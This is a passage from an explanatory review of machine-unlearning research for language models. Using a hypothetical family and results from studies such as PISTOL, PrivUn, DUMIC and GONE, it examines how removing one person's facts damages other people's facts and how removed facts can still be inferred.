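RWKU compares a model after unlearning with the original model. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, argue for comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the deleted data. Because retraining also changes some answers, they count as damage only the errors that retraining would have avoided. They compare the models example by example, because an average can look good even when the unlearned model does badly on a few examples close to the deleted ones.

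Their simplest result concerns gradient ascent in linear regression. If $x_f$ is the removed example and $x_q$ is one that should stay, the extra squared error on $x_q$, compared with retraining, is approximately

$$\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2 \cdot c \cdot \sigma^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data, and $c$ depends on the removed example and the amount of unlearning but not on $x_q$. The inner product $\langle x_q, x_f\rangle$ is large when the two examples point in similar directions, and doubling it quadruples the damage. Dolgova and Stich saw a similar pattern in image classifiers. When they removed the digit 9 from a handwritten-digit classifier, the digits with representations most similar to those of 9 lost the most accuracy.

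A retrained model is a fair reference for images, where everyone knows which ones the developer deleted, but it works less well for Xavier. An unlearning method that erased his job might appear to have done no damage when compared with a model retrained without his whole web page. For people who share facts with a requester, the original model is the safer reference, because comparing against it at least reveals the loss.

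Further training on the retain set may also protect less than a test suggests. Dolgova and Stich study a simplified model of a related method, which replaces the removed labels with random ones. They prove that further training can restore agreement with a retrained model on every retained example and still leave errors on new examples that resemble the removed ones. The ELUDe experiments were more encouraging, since models mostly answered new questions about the neighbors they had trained on, but nobody had listed those neighbors' own relatives.

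### How far the damage spreads

A company could check all of Camila's family and coauthors for damage, but the damage can spread beyond them. Su, Shah and Le (2026) tested how far it spreads in *PreUnlearn*. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics, drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, and made two models unlearn each set with three algorithms. With every model and algorithm, the ability to predict text fell most on the forget set, less on other passages about the same topic, and least on other topics.

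They also gave one model, Llama 3.1 8B, multiple-choice questions before and after gradient ascent. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics. Since the last two drops are similar and far more facts lie outside a topic than inside it, most of the lost facts may have nothing to do with the request. However, gradient ascent without a retain set is unusually destructive, and the other two algorithms had much smaller effects.

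Su and colleagues could partly predict the damage before unlearning. Their predictor used features such as the distance in meaning between the forget set and the passages at risk. For gradient ascent on Llama, it explained about 82% of the variation in damage when they held out each topic in turn, and about 71% on a final topic they had set aside. A company could use a predictor like this to decide which groups of facts to check or add to the retain set. It predicts damage to sets of passages, so it would not show whether the model will forget a single fact, such as what Xavier teaches.

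Some of the damage is wrong answers rather than missing ones. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares a model before and after it was trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about other people and things, the retrained model more often left answers blank, got facts wrong or assigned someone the wrong role. The differences were mild and almost disappeared on other kinds of prompts. Still, misstating Xavier's job could harm him more than giving no answer.

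### Why facts of the same form suffer together

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) shows why unlearning one fact can affect unrelated ones. A model can make "Paris" a less likely ending for "The capital of France is" in several ways. It could lose the link between Paris and France, some of its understanding of the word "capital", or some of its understanding that an answer should follow "is". Ordinary unlearning does some of each. By the paper's measure, unlearning the French capital also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the target fact.

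The 84% figure is the cosine similarity between the weight changes that unlearning each fact would cause. It does not mean that the model became 84% worse at naming Madrid. Much of the similarity comes from the hidden states just before the answer, which are nearly the same for both sentences. "Camila's husband is Xavier" has the same form as other sentences that name someone's husband, so unlearning it may also weaken the model's knowledge of who is married to whom among people who have never met Camila.

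Sondej and Yang's remedy is to find the components that many hidden states and gradients share and remove them before computing the weight change. The remaining components are more specific to the fact. They developed the method for hazardous technical knowledge, where it did about 30 times less damage to general performance than the best earlier method they tested. Whether it could separate one marriage from another is an open question.

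Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested the role of shared representations by changing the model instead of the unlearning method. They trained six small models of 254 million weights each on English Wikipedia, reserving a small group of components in every layer for biology. For part of the training, biology articles could change only that group, and the model trained on some other articles with the group switched off. The share of training done this way ranged from none to all, so the models differed in how separately they represented biology from everything else.

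They then made all six models unlearn biology with three methods and compared the damage to other subjects at the same level of forgetting:

| Method | What it does | Damage in the least separated model, relative to the most separated ones |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | Gradient ascent on biology, concentrating on confident predictions, with training on other subjects | About 4 times as much |
| RMU | Pushes the hidden states for biology text in random directions and holds other hidden states in place | About 4 times as much |
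| WDR | Trains on other subjects while pushing the weights away from their original values | About 1.3 times as much |

The WDR difference is within the margin of error. RMU did very little damage to other subjects in any model, so its ratio is based on small losses. Medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects closest to biology, were damaged more than the rest. None of the methods trained on those subjects, so they were unprotected.

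Because the data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models, this is good evidence that shared representations cause part of the damage, though Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed other properties of the models. Some of what Xavier could lose therefore depends on how the developer trained the model, long before Camila made her request. A developer can plan to keep knowledge of biology in separate components, but it can't reserve components for every person who might make a request, and knowledge of a marriage would belong in two people's components at once.

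### Removing one contract from a network

None of these experiments removed a fact that links two parties. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*, did so with PISTOL, a set of invented contracts. Each contract connects two companies, or a company and an employee, and has 20 details such as the signing date. The researchers trained models on the contracts and then tried to remove one. Their deviation score combines two failures:

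$$DS = 100\sqrt{F^2 + (1-R)^2}$$

$F$ measures how well the model still answers questions about the removed contract, and $R$ measures how well it answers questions about the others. Both range from 0 to 1, and a perfect removal has $F = 0$.

One experiment used three networks of ten companies. With gradient ascent on Llama 2, the deviation score was 43.0 when nine contracts joined the companies in a chain, 46.9 with 21 contracts, and 57.6 when every company had a contract with every other. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer a substitute answer such as "I don't know", the score stayed between 22.0 and 23.0.

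Nearly all of the rise in scores came from $F$, which went from 0.43 to 0.58, so the model was still answering questions about the contract it should have forgotten. $R$ stayed above 0.99 in all three networks, so the higher scores don't show greater losses for the other companies. This is partly because Qiu and colleagues chose training settings that kept $R$ above a minimum, so extra difficulty would show up mainly as incomplete forgetting. The experiment suggests that a company trying to remove someone with as many connections as Camila will either remove less or have to use more aggressive training, which would probably damage more of what the model knows about other people.

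A second experiment shows more clearly who loses. Qiu and colleagues removed either a sales contract or an employment contract, then tested one contract of each type that had no connection to the parties involved. With gradient ascent on Llama 2, the scores were:

| Removed contract | Unconnected sales contract | Unconnected employment contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Employment | 0.95 | 0.74 |

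The damage fell on records of the same type, even though they belonged to strangers. This fits Sondej and Yang's account. It also suggests that removing the fact of Camila's marriage could put the model's knowledge of another couple's marriage at greater risk than its knowledge of Xavier's teaching job.

Qiu and colleagues also added friends, coauthors and teachers to TOFU's independent author profiles. With gradient ascent, an author with many connections scored 5.9 points worse than an author with few, up from 3.4 points before the change. One possible reason for the small effect is that they wrote the new relationships only into the profile of the author to be removed, and not into the friends' and coauthors' own profiles. In real text, Dana's page would name Camila too.

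### Enron and the people who did not ask

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, used about 500,000 real emails that a US regulator had made public, from employees of the American energy company Enron. They extracted private details such as email addresses, each paired with a person's name, and trained a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights on the emails and some news articles. They then applied 19 unlearning methods, many of them variants of one another, to some of the private records, and asked the model for both those records and the ones they had not tried to remove.

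The table shows how often the model gave the right detail when the list covered 20% of the records.

| Method | Listed records | Unlisted records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.53% of all records | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| NPO | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| DPO | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| RMU | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| WHP (training on generic substitutes) | 1.59% | 0.70% |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 12.20% | 13.13% |
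| Swapping answers between people | 30.73% | 28.33% |

Each method suppressed the unlisted records to nearly the same extent as the listed ones. With gradient ascent and NPO, listing only 5% of the records pushed direct recall of all of them below 1%. Gradient ascent left the model's MMLU score unchanged at 52.59.

To find out which unlisted records suffered most, Chen and colleagues gave each one a forgetting score, the fall in the log-probability of the private detail $y$ after a question $x$:

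$$FS = \log P_{\text{before}}(y\mid x) - \log P_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)$$

They compared the scores with three measures of how closely a record was related to the listed ones. The best predictor was gradient similarity, which is high when two records push the model's weights in the same direction. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.73 with gradient ascent and 0.55 with NPO. Similarity between hidden states reached only 0.36. Closeness in the network of who had written to whom had almost no correlation with forgetting (−0.05). After the unlearning, the model became more likely to produce the address of one of the best-connected people in the network.

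This result is stronger than that of the GradSim experiments, in which gradient similarity did not predict damage to facts that should stay the same. The difference may arise because the Enron questions all follow one template, and records that differ only in a name and an address are likely to have similar gradients. The effect also occurs with facts other than emails. When Chen and colleagues listed a fifth of the birth dates and birthplaces in TOFU for removal, gradient ascent reduced direct recall of the rest from 42% to zero.

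Chen and colleagues regard the spread as useful. They assume that a developer wants to remove every private record but can find only some of them, so the rest should be removed too. They exploit the effect by choosing records whose gradients are most typical of the whole set. Choosing 10% of the records this way worked about as well as choosing half at random.

If the listed records belonged to people who asked to be forgotten, and the others to people who did not, requests from one person in five would have removed about 97% of the model's ability to give the details of the other four. Many of those people would be pleased or would never notice, but a consultant who wants clients to find her address would not be pleased, and nobody would have asked her. The retrained model that Chen and colleagues use for comparison doesn't show how much the model should still know about the others, because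 they trained it without any of the private records. The right comparison would be a model trained on everything except the listed fifth, which would presumably still know most of the rest.

Other removals may not do this, for two reasons. First, the training used only news articles as examples to preserve, so nothing in it protected the unlisted people. Adding their records to the retain set would probably have protected many of them, as it did for the neighbors in ELUDe. Second, a company rarely removes a fifth of a dataset at once, although requests do accumulate.

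Most methods also hid the records more than they erased them. Chen and colleagues found that further training could often bring back private details for both listed and unlisted people. Ordinary users could therefore lose access to the address of someone who never made a request, while a determined attacker might still recover it.

### Contact details and marriages

PISTOL and PrivUn seem to disagree about whether connections between people matter, but they measured different outcomes. In PISTOL, Qiu and colleagues found that more connections made removal harder, and the rise in deviation scores mostly reflected incomplete forgetting of the target. In PrivUn, Chen and colleagues found that forgetting did not depend on the network at all. Their correlation concerned losses to everyone else.

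PrivUn and PISTOL also use different data. PrivUn's network came from the emails' senders and recipients, but its questions did not ask about those relationships. An email address is about one person, so forgetting one employee's address does not logically require forgetting the address of somebody she wrote to. In PISTOL, the removed contract is itself the connection between parties, and other contracts in the network name the same parties. Chen and colleagues similarly contrast isolated private details with general knowledge, whose parts depend on each other.

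The Enron and PISTOL experiments mostly agree on who is harmed. In both, unlearning damaged records of the same form that belonged to unconnected people. Xavier and Wyatt's marriage has the same form as every other marriage, so unlearning it may damage the model's knowledge of strangers. The marriage also connects the two men and supports other facts about them. Wu and colleagues' experiments on invented families are the closest test of such facts, and they also found losses among facts that should have been kept. Neither Enron's address book nor PISTOL's contracts can show how much Xavier in particular would lose.

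A company should therefore check not only Camila's relatives and coauthors but also people with no link to her whose facts have the same form, such as other married couples, other coauthors and other people from Tucson. Gradient similarity could help choose them, at least where the records follow a template.

### When a user supplies the removed fact

The losses so far concern what a model can recall. Unlearning can also stop a model from using information that a user has just given it. Suppose Dana pastes her CV into a chatbot and asks for a short biography. The CV lists her joint paper with Camila Flores, so the model can read what it needs there without remembering anything about Camila.

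In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can still use unlearned information when it appears in the prompt. They applied six unlearning methods to Gemma 2B and Qwen3 8B, targeting 5% of TOFU's data on fictitious authors. They then asked each question with and without the correct answer in the prompt, and had another language model grade the replies from 0 to 1. All six methods impaired the models' use of the supplied answer, though UNDIAL did little harm to Qwen.

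RMU performed worst. Even with the answer in the prompt, the models scored 0.00 and 0.05, and the Gemma model produced strings of repeated nonsense. NPO scored above 0.8 on both models, but its errors could be harder to spot. In one example, the prompt stated that an author grew up in Karachi, but the model replied that she grew up in Tokyo and described how Japan's geology had shaped her writing. For Dana, a biography that credits her paper to the wrong coauthor would be more harmful than gibberish, because she might not notice the error.

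Peng and colleagues attribute the problem to the penalty on the forgotten answers. Training makes the words of the answer less likely, and that effect carries over to prompts in which the same words appear as evidence. Their solution adds a third term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{J} = -\lambda_f L_f + \lambda_r L_r + \lambda_c\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_w(\cdot\mid q,c)\,\|\,p_{\text{orig}}(\cdot\mid q,c)\big)$$

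$L_f$ and $L_r$ are the losses on the forget and retain sets, and the $\lambda$ values weight each term. The new term penalizes the treated model $p_w$ for responding differently from the original model $p_{\text{orig}}$ when the prompt contains a question $q$ and a text $c$ that answers it.

With this term, RMU's scores on supplied text rose to 0.99 and 0.97, and NPO's to 0.98 and 0.95. The models performed about as well as before on other facts. The results were similar on PISTOL's contracts. Forgetting became slightly weaker in some cases. For example, NPO's score on Gemma when the prompt did not contain the answer rose from 0.19 to 0.25.

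The fix works well for Dana and does Camila little harm, since the model only repeats what Dana already has. But the company must train on prompts that contain facts about Camila, so it has to keep processing her data to make the model forget her properly. The fix also doesn't help someone who has no document to paste. Xavier could tell the chatbot that Camila is his wife and get sensible help with an anniversary letter, but a stranger who asked about him would still not learn that he is married.

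## How a removed fact can be inferred from what the model still knows

Suppose Camila mainly wants to hide that Wyatt is her child, and the company removes that fact from the model. The model no longer answers "Wyatt Ross" when someone asks about her children. But it can still name Xavier as her husband and as Wyatt's father, so anyone who asks who her husband is and who Wyatt's father is can infer that Wyatt is her child. To prevent that, the company has to remove one of those two facts as well, and both are also about Xavier.

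### Two ways to block one deduction

Wu and colleagues describe such deductions with rules. The one at work here is

$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y)$$

If X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the facts a model holds and $\mathcal{R}$ the rules. The deductive closure, $\Omega(\mathcal{K},\mathcal{R})$, is the smallest set that contains $\mathcal{K}$ and to which the rules can add nothing new. An unlearning method that removes a set of facts $U$ has deeply unlearned the target fact $k$ if

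$$k \notin \Omega(\mathcal{K}\setminus U,\ \mathcal{R})$$

Wu and colleagues call it superficial unlearning when a method removes the target but leaves it deducible.

A method could meet this definition by erasing everything, so they also define a minimal deep unlearning set, $U^*$. Removing $U^*$ makes the target impossible to deduce, but removing any smaller part of $U^*$ does not:

$$k \notin \Omega(\mathcal{K}\setminus U^*,\mathcal{R}) \quad\text{and}\quad k \in \Omega(\mathcal{K}\setminus U,\mathcal{R})\ \text{ for every } U \subsetneq U^*$$

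Camila's case has two minimal sets, each made up of the target and one supporting fact.

| Removed along with the target | What the model keeps | Who else loses a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Camila's husband is Xavier | Wyatt's father is Xavier | Xavier |
| Wyatt's father is Xavier | Camila's husband is Xavier | Wyatt and Xavier |

Both sets are equally good by the definition, although only the marriage is clearly Camila's data. Choosing the second set removes the record of who a boy's father is, even though the boy didn't ask for anything to be removed.

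The company doesn't face this choice if Camila asks to be forgotten completely, because it then removes the marriage anyway. In the rules that Wu and colleagues print, every person in the conclusion also appears in a premise, so once no remaining fact mentions Camila, the rules can't produce one that does. The choice matters when she asks to hide only one fact, or when the company decides to keep the marriage because it is Xavier's data too. In the second case, the company has to remove the fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father.

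Both options are more complicated in a real model, which may store "Xavier's wife is Camila" separately from "Camila's husband is Xavier". The company would then have to remove both versions to block the deduction.

### Hiding one fact in a family of 100

Wu and colleagues tested deep unlearning on EDU-RELAT, a dataset of 100 invented people, including Camila, Xavier and Wyatt. It spans four generations and has 48 rules about family relationships. Finding the best minimal set of facts to remove can be computationally intractable, so the researchers generate a sample of minimal sets. Their algorithm finds each combination of facts that implies the target and removes one fact at random from each. It does the same for every fact it has just removed, then restores any it didn't need to remove.

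For more than half of the facts in the dataset, repeated runs found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts to remove. Some targets required removing more than ten facts. A company trying to hide one family relationship may therefore be able to choose among many sets, which remove different facts about different relatives.

Two of the ten rules printed for the child relation are doubtful because, read literally, they make a child's spouse a child of the same parents. If the experiments used those rules as printed, some sets include facts that nobody needed to remove.

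Wu and colleagues score a method on two measures:

$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U^*}\frac{|U\cap U^*|}{|U^*|}, \qquad \text{Accuracy} = \frac{|(\mathcal{K}\setminus U^*)\setminus U|}{|\mathcal{K}\setminus U^*|}$$

Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, calculated for whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of all facts outside that set that the model still knows. A method that removed only the target and the fact of who Wyatt's parents are would score 1 on both, so a method can get a perfect score even when it makes the model forget something about Wyatt. A recall of 0.8 is only partial success, because one surviving fact from a minimal set can be enough to make the target deducible again.

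The researchers trained four models on the dataset until the models had memorized it, then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time. The table shows accuracy once recall reached at least 0.8. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to overlearn the target, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | WHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
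| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both measures. Even at the best result, 0.77, hiding one fact made the model lose about 160 of the dataset's 700 facts. Gradient ascent could remove only the target fact without much other loss, so most of the damage came from trying to prevent that fact from being deduced.

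Unlearning damaged family facts more than biographical ones. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 0.8 for birth years, birthplaces and jobs but was only 0.6 for family relationships. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the facts targeted for removal also being family facts. That fits the experiments on contracts and emails, where losses occurred among records of the same form. In Camila's case, the model would be more likely to forget who Xavier's relatives are than what he does for a living. None of the four methods trained on a retain set, though, and a company that used a retain set would probably do less damage.

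### Evidence that falls short of proof

People also draw conclusions that no strict rule supports. Someone who reads that a woman attends a company's board meetings and signs its executive decisions may conclude that she runs it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of evidence in models that had unlearned 200 real facts from YAGO3-10, a knowledge graph based largely on Wikipedia and Wikidata.

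After unlearning, they asked the model about facts surrounding each target and kept those it affirmed with enough confidence. They linked these into chains of up to three facts that ran from the target's subject to its object. A second language model then read only those facts and rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they implied the target. The unlearning score is the average relative fall in that rating:

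$$\mathrm{UES} = \mathbb{E}_{e}\left[\frac{f(G_e,e)-f(G_e^{\mathcal{A}},e)}{f(G_e,e)}\right]$$

$e$ is the target, $f$ is the rating, and $G_e$ and $G_e^{\mathcal{A}}$ are the supporting facts before and after unlearning. A score of 1 means that the remaining facts do not support the target at all.

In most settings, this score was at least 20% lower than one based on the target fact alone. With gradient ascent on Llama 3 8B, for example, it was 0.622 instead of 0.796. Some of the largest percentage drops, such as one from 0.027 to 0.007, mean little because the method had hardly removed the target fact.

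One fact targeted for removal was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model's confidence in this fact was too low to count as knowledge. But the model retained the facts that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the target from those two facts, although an architect known for work with a company may not have designed all of that company's buildings.

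By this looser standard, Camila's marriage might be inferable from the fact that she and Xavier moved to the same town in the same year. To prevent that, a company might have to remove where Xavier lives or when he moved there.

Wei and colleagues also found a conflict between forgetting the target and preserving the facts near it. When at least 80% of a model's answers about those nearby facts stayed the same, most of the supporting facts also survived. One method, SCRUB, scored 0.658 on Llama with supporting facts included, but left only 14.5% of the nearby answers unchanged.

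The ratings seem reasonably reliable. On 50 targets, they correlated strongly with ratings by three PhD students, though the judge sometimes missed an inference that took several steps. The students also missed some routes in graphs of 50 to 100 facts.

### When the model makes the inference itself

A model may combine facts itself, so the user doesn't have to. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) tests this with facts from Wikidata and from ConceptNet, a graph of common-sense knowledge. A method trains only on a direct question about the fact to forget. The test also includes paraphrases, reversed questions and questions that chain two or three facts. If the target is Einstein's Nobel Prize, a chained question might be "Which physicist who developed relativity won a Nobel Prize?"

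The table shows the Wikidata results. In the three middle columns, 1 means the reply shared no words with the right answer. In the last column, 1 means the model fully reproduced the right answers about facts it should keep. NEDS, the researchers' own method, adds to NPO a penalty for forgetting facts closely related to the target.

| Model and method | Direct | Reversed | Chained | Kept facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
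| Llama 3 8B, before | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| Llama 3 8B, NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| Mistral 7B, before | 0.253 | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.653 |
| Mistral 7B, NPO | 0.992 | 0.730 | 0.998 | 0.717 |
| Mistral 7B, NEDS | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 | 0.839 |

After NEDS, Mistral's answers to direct questions contained no part of the right answer, but its answers to many reversed questions still contained much of it. A company that tested only "Who is Camila's husband?" could miss that asking "Who is Xavier's wife?" still revealed the marriage.

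The near-perfect scores on chained questions show only that the model doesn't produce the answer when a question combines several facts. NEDS is designed to preserve related facts, so a user might still be able to ask for each one separately and combine them to infer the removed fact. If so, NEDS would not achieve deep unlearning as Wu and colleagues define it.

The scores for kept facts are also a poor measure of what the model forgets about other people. Dahal and colleagues chose facts about the same subject as the target, from a different family of relations and with objects more than three links away from the removed one. After the fact of Camila's marriage was removed, the test could therefore check her birthplace but not Xavier's job. Some of these scores rose after unlearning, which suggests that they measure something besides preservation.

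### Searching for the cheapest cut

Research on multi-hop editing works forward from a changed fact to its consequences. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, work backward from a target to the facts that support it. Their method, DUMIC, has four steps:

1. Starting from the target's subject, such as Camila, it asks the model for related people and things, then for whatever is related to those, until some chains reach the target's object, such as Wyatt. It also decodes names from the model's intermediate layers, because these can include people the model doesn't mention in its reply.
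2. A second language model discards chains that do not support the target.
3. The original model answers a multiple-choice question about each remaining fact. DUMIC drops the facts it doesn't know and uses its confidence in each of the others as the price of removing it.
4. DUMIC selects the cheapest set of facts that breaks every chain.

If $\mathcal{C}$ is the collection of all sets that break every chain and $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$, the last step is

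$$C^* \in \arg\min_{C\in\mathcal{C}} \sum_{t\in C} u(t)$$

An ordinary unlearning algorithm then removes $C^*$ together with the target.

Wang and colleagues extracted 4,122 facts from the Harry Potter books. For each of two models, they chose as targets the 100 known facts with the most supporting chains. They compared removing only the targets, the targets with every supporting fact that DUMIC found, and the targets with the minimum cut. These three approaches removed 100, 616 and 236 facts respectively from Qwen3.5-27B, and 100, 639 and 232 from Gemma4-31B.

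In each cell below, the first number measures how far unlearning weakened the supporting chains, where 1 means it broke them all. The second is the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same.

| Model and algorithm | Targets only | All supporting facts | Cheapest cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.799 / 0.885 | 0.963 / 0.707 | 0.926 / 0.745 |
| Qwen, NPO with a retain set | 0.555 / 0.948 | 0.947 / 0.613 | 0.883 / 0.891 |
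| Gemma, gradient ascent | 0.552 / 0.888 | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.690 / 0.905 |
| Gemma, NPO with a retain set | 0.387 / 0.926 | 0.999 / 0.196 | 0.583 / 0.844 |

The cut worked best on Qwen with NPO and a retain set, where it weakened the chains nearly as much as removing everything did and preserved far more nearby knowledge. On Gemma, it also avoided severe damage, but many chains remained.

This may be partly because DUMIC can cut only the chains it finds. Decoding names from the intermediate layers raised the number of verified chains from 828 to 1,376 on Gemma and from 2,218 to 2,618 on Qwen, but the search still found no valid chain for 7% of the targets on Gemma and 4% on Qwen. The method also became less effective with more requests, as the average score for weakened chains on Qwen fell from 0.915 with 100 targets to 0.729 with 200.

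To check whether the cut helped only because it used more training examples, Wang and colleagues gave the targets-only option 236 examples too. The cut still weakened the chains more with all five algorithms they tested, by 0.033 to 0.167, but it also changed more answers about nearby facts in every case.

That second score understates the losses, because "nearby facts" excludes all the supporting facts. The cut for Qwen removed 136 facts besides the targets, and if one of them was the name of somebody's father, the score would not include that loss.

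### Whose facts are cheapest

The weight DUMIC gives a fact doesn't depend on whom the fact is about. To see the effect, suppose that Camila also has a daughter, Nora, who is Wyatt's sister. A second chain then implies that Wyatt is Camila's child. Nora and the confidence values are invented for this example.

| Chain | Fact | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Through Xavier | Camila's husband is Xavier | 0.95 |
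| Through Xavier | Wyatt's father is Xavier | 0.60 |
| Through Nora | Camila's child is Nora | 0.80 |
| Through Nora | Wyatt's sister is Nora | 0.70 |

DUMIC has to remove at least one fact from each chain. The choice with the lowest total weight, 1.30, removes the facts about who Wyatt's father and sister are. Removing the two facts that name Camila would have a total weight of 1.75. The model would keep the facts about Camila's marriage and daughter but lose two facts about Wyatt that don't mention her. A company could change this by giving a higher weight to facts that don't name the requester, though who should choose which facts to remove is a question about consent.

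The removal penalties suggest that people whom a model knows less well would lose more facts, though Wang and colleagues do not test this. If the model is less sure of facts about a private person than about a celebrity, removing the private person's facts will carry a smaller penalty.

Some evidence supports the first part of that argument. *LMEnt* (2025) tracks a model during its original training and finds that it recalls facts better when their subject and answer often appear together. But the model also forgot some facts it had seen more than a thousand times and learned some it had seen ten times or fewer. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) studies further training on new text and finds that how often a subject had appeared earlier best predicted whether models learned updated facts about it.

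Rare facts may also be easier to erase. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) describes this pattern in small models trained on fake biographies and in OLMo-7B, which was trained on real text.

DUMIC may not always remove facts about obscure people to keep facts about famous ones. It ignores facts that the model barely knows, which protects some obscure people. Under the loosest cutoff that Wang and colleagues tabulate, a fact counts as known only if the model gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.5. If that probability is the penalty for removing a fact, penalties range only from 0.5 to 1. Removing one famous fact that breaks two chains of inference then never carries a larger penalty than removing two obscure facts that break one each, so a fact's position in the chains can matter more than its fame. The penalty also depends on how well the model knows the fact, not on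 how famous the person is, so removing the fact of a private person's marriage to a celebrity may carry a high penalty.

The choice of algorithm matters too. Shah and colleagues found that gradient ascent with a KL penalty did the most damage to well-connected facts, and they point out that this contradicts the view that dense, popular knowledge is always harder to remove. When two removals are otherwise similar, the model would probably lose more of its knowledge about less-known people. Confirming this would require sorting the removed facts by how well known their subjects are, and Wang and colleagues do not report such a breakdown.

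### Finding a person through relatives and records

A model can also stop answering direct questions about a person while information about them remains accessible in other ways. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, tested this on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Their benchmark, IDUnlearn-Bench, has 60 synthetic people, each with 24 images, personal records and relationships to others. The researchers trained models on direct questions about these people, made the models unlearn five of them, and then tested the models with different kinds of questions.

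The table shows results on three sizes of Qwen3-VL for MMUN-Lang, a method that changes only those weights in the language part of the model that matter most for the people to be forgotten. To answer relational questions, the model must use relationships and other clues, for example to identify a relative. The last column shows the score that guessing can achieve, measured on a model that never saw the profiles.

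| Model size | Direct questions, before and after | Relational questions, before and after | Relational questions, profiles never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | 98.57% → 40.00% | 77.78% → 46.67% | 27.78% |
| 4 billion weights | 98.57% → 44.76% | 71.11% → 75.56% | 24.44% |
| 8 billion weights | 98.57% → 14.29% | 71.11% → 33.33% | 28.89% |

The problem is clearest in the middle model, which lost more than half of its direct answers but did no worse on relational questions. The largest model fell almost to guessing on relational questions, but its accuracy on direct questions about people it should have remembered also fell, from 100% to 64%. With only five people to forget, a few answers can shift these percentages noticeably.

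Reversed questions were again a weak point. Sun and colleagues looked at pairs of people and attributes that the models had originally answered correctly in both directions. After MMUN-Lang, the three models could still give the attribute from the person for 17%, 40% and 4% of the pairs, but they could name the person from the attribute for 67%, 100% and 60%. Some other models gave the attribute more often than the person.

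Details that many people share survived more often than unique ones. Averaged over 15 runs, at least one kind of question still recovered a person's nationality 83% of the time and their ID number 31% of the time. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on other people with the same nationality keeps the shared answer available. A relationship might survive in a similar way. If the company keeps training on Xavier's data and those data name his wife, the model may retain the link that Camila wants removed.

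Unlearning sometimes appeared to increase a privacy risk. After MMUN-Lang, the smallest model's score for confirming that two pieces of evidence belonged to the same forgotten person rose from 42.5% to 92.5%. The model may have just become more likely to answer yes, since yes was always the correct answer and the score rose by a similar amount for people it should have remembered.

### How much has to go

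None of these experiments shows the least a company would have to remove for a given level of protection. Massny, Bitar and colleagues (2026), in *The Right to Be Forgotten under Correlation*, answer that question for a simple kind of dataset. Somebody wants item $X_0$ erased. The other items, $X_1$ to $X_n$, form a chain in which each one depends directly only on the one before it, and every item is either 0 or 1. An algorithm considers each item separately and either releases it or leaves a blank. If $\mathbf{Y}$ is what it outputs, the leakage about the erased item is

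$$\mathcal{L} = \log \max_{\mathbf{y},x,x'} \frac{\Pr(\mathbf{Y}=\mathbf{y}\mid X_0=x)}{\Pr(\mathbf{Y}=\mathbf{y}\mid X_0=x')}$$

Leakage is zero if every output is equally likely whatever the erased value was. Utility is the expected share of the other items that the algorithm releases:

$$\nu = \frac{\Pr(Y_1=X_1)+\dots+\Pr(Y_n=X_n)}{n}$$

In the researchers' numerical example, a 0 is followed by a 1 with probability 0.01, and a 1 is followed by a 0 with probability 0.8. A 1 immediately after the erased item is 20 times as likely if the erased item was a 1 as if it was a 0. Two places away the ratio is about 4, three places away it is 1.6, and four places away it is 1.1. A 0 is much weaker evidence, with a ratio of 1.24 at most.

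Suppose a company accepts a ratio of up to 2. It can blank the first two items and release all the rest. It can also release some of the 0s in the first two places, but never a 1. It has to blank some 0s too, because if it blanked only the 1s, a reader could infer that any blanked item was a 1.

The best algorithm treats leakage as a budget. Releasing more of the 0s early on leaves less room to release later items. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the leakage allowed at item $t$, and $R_t$ is the probability of releasing that item, the best achievable total from that point on is

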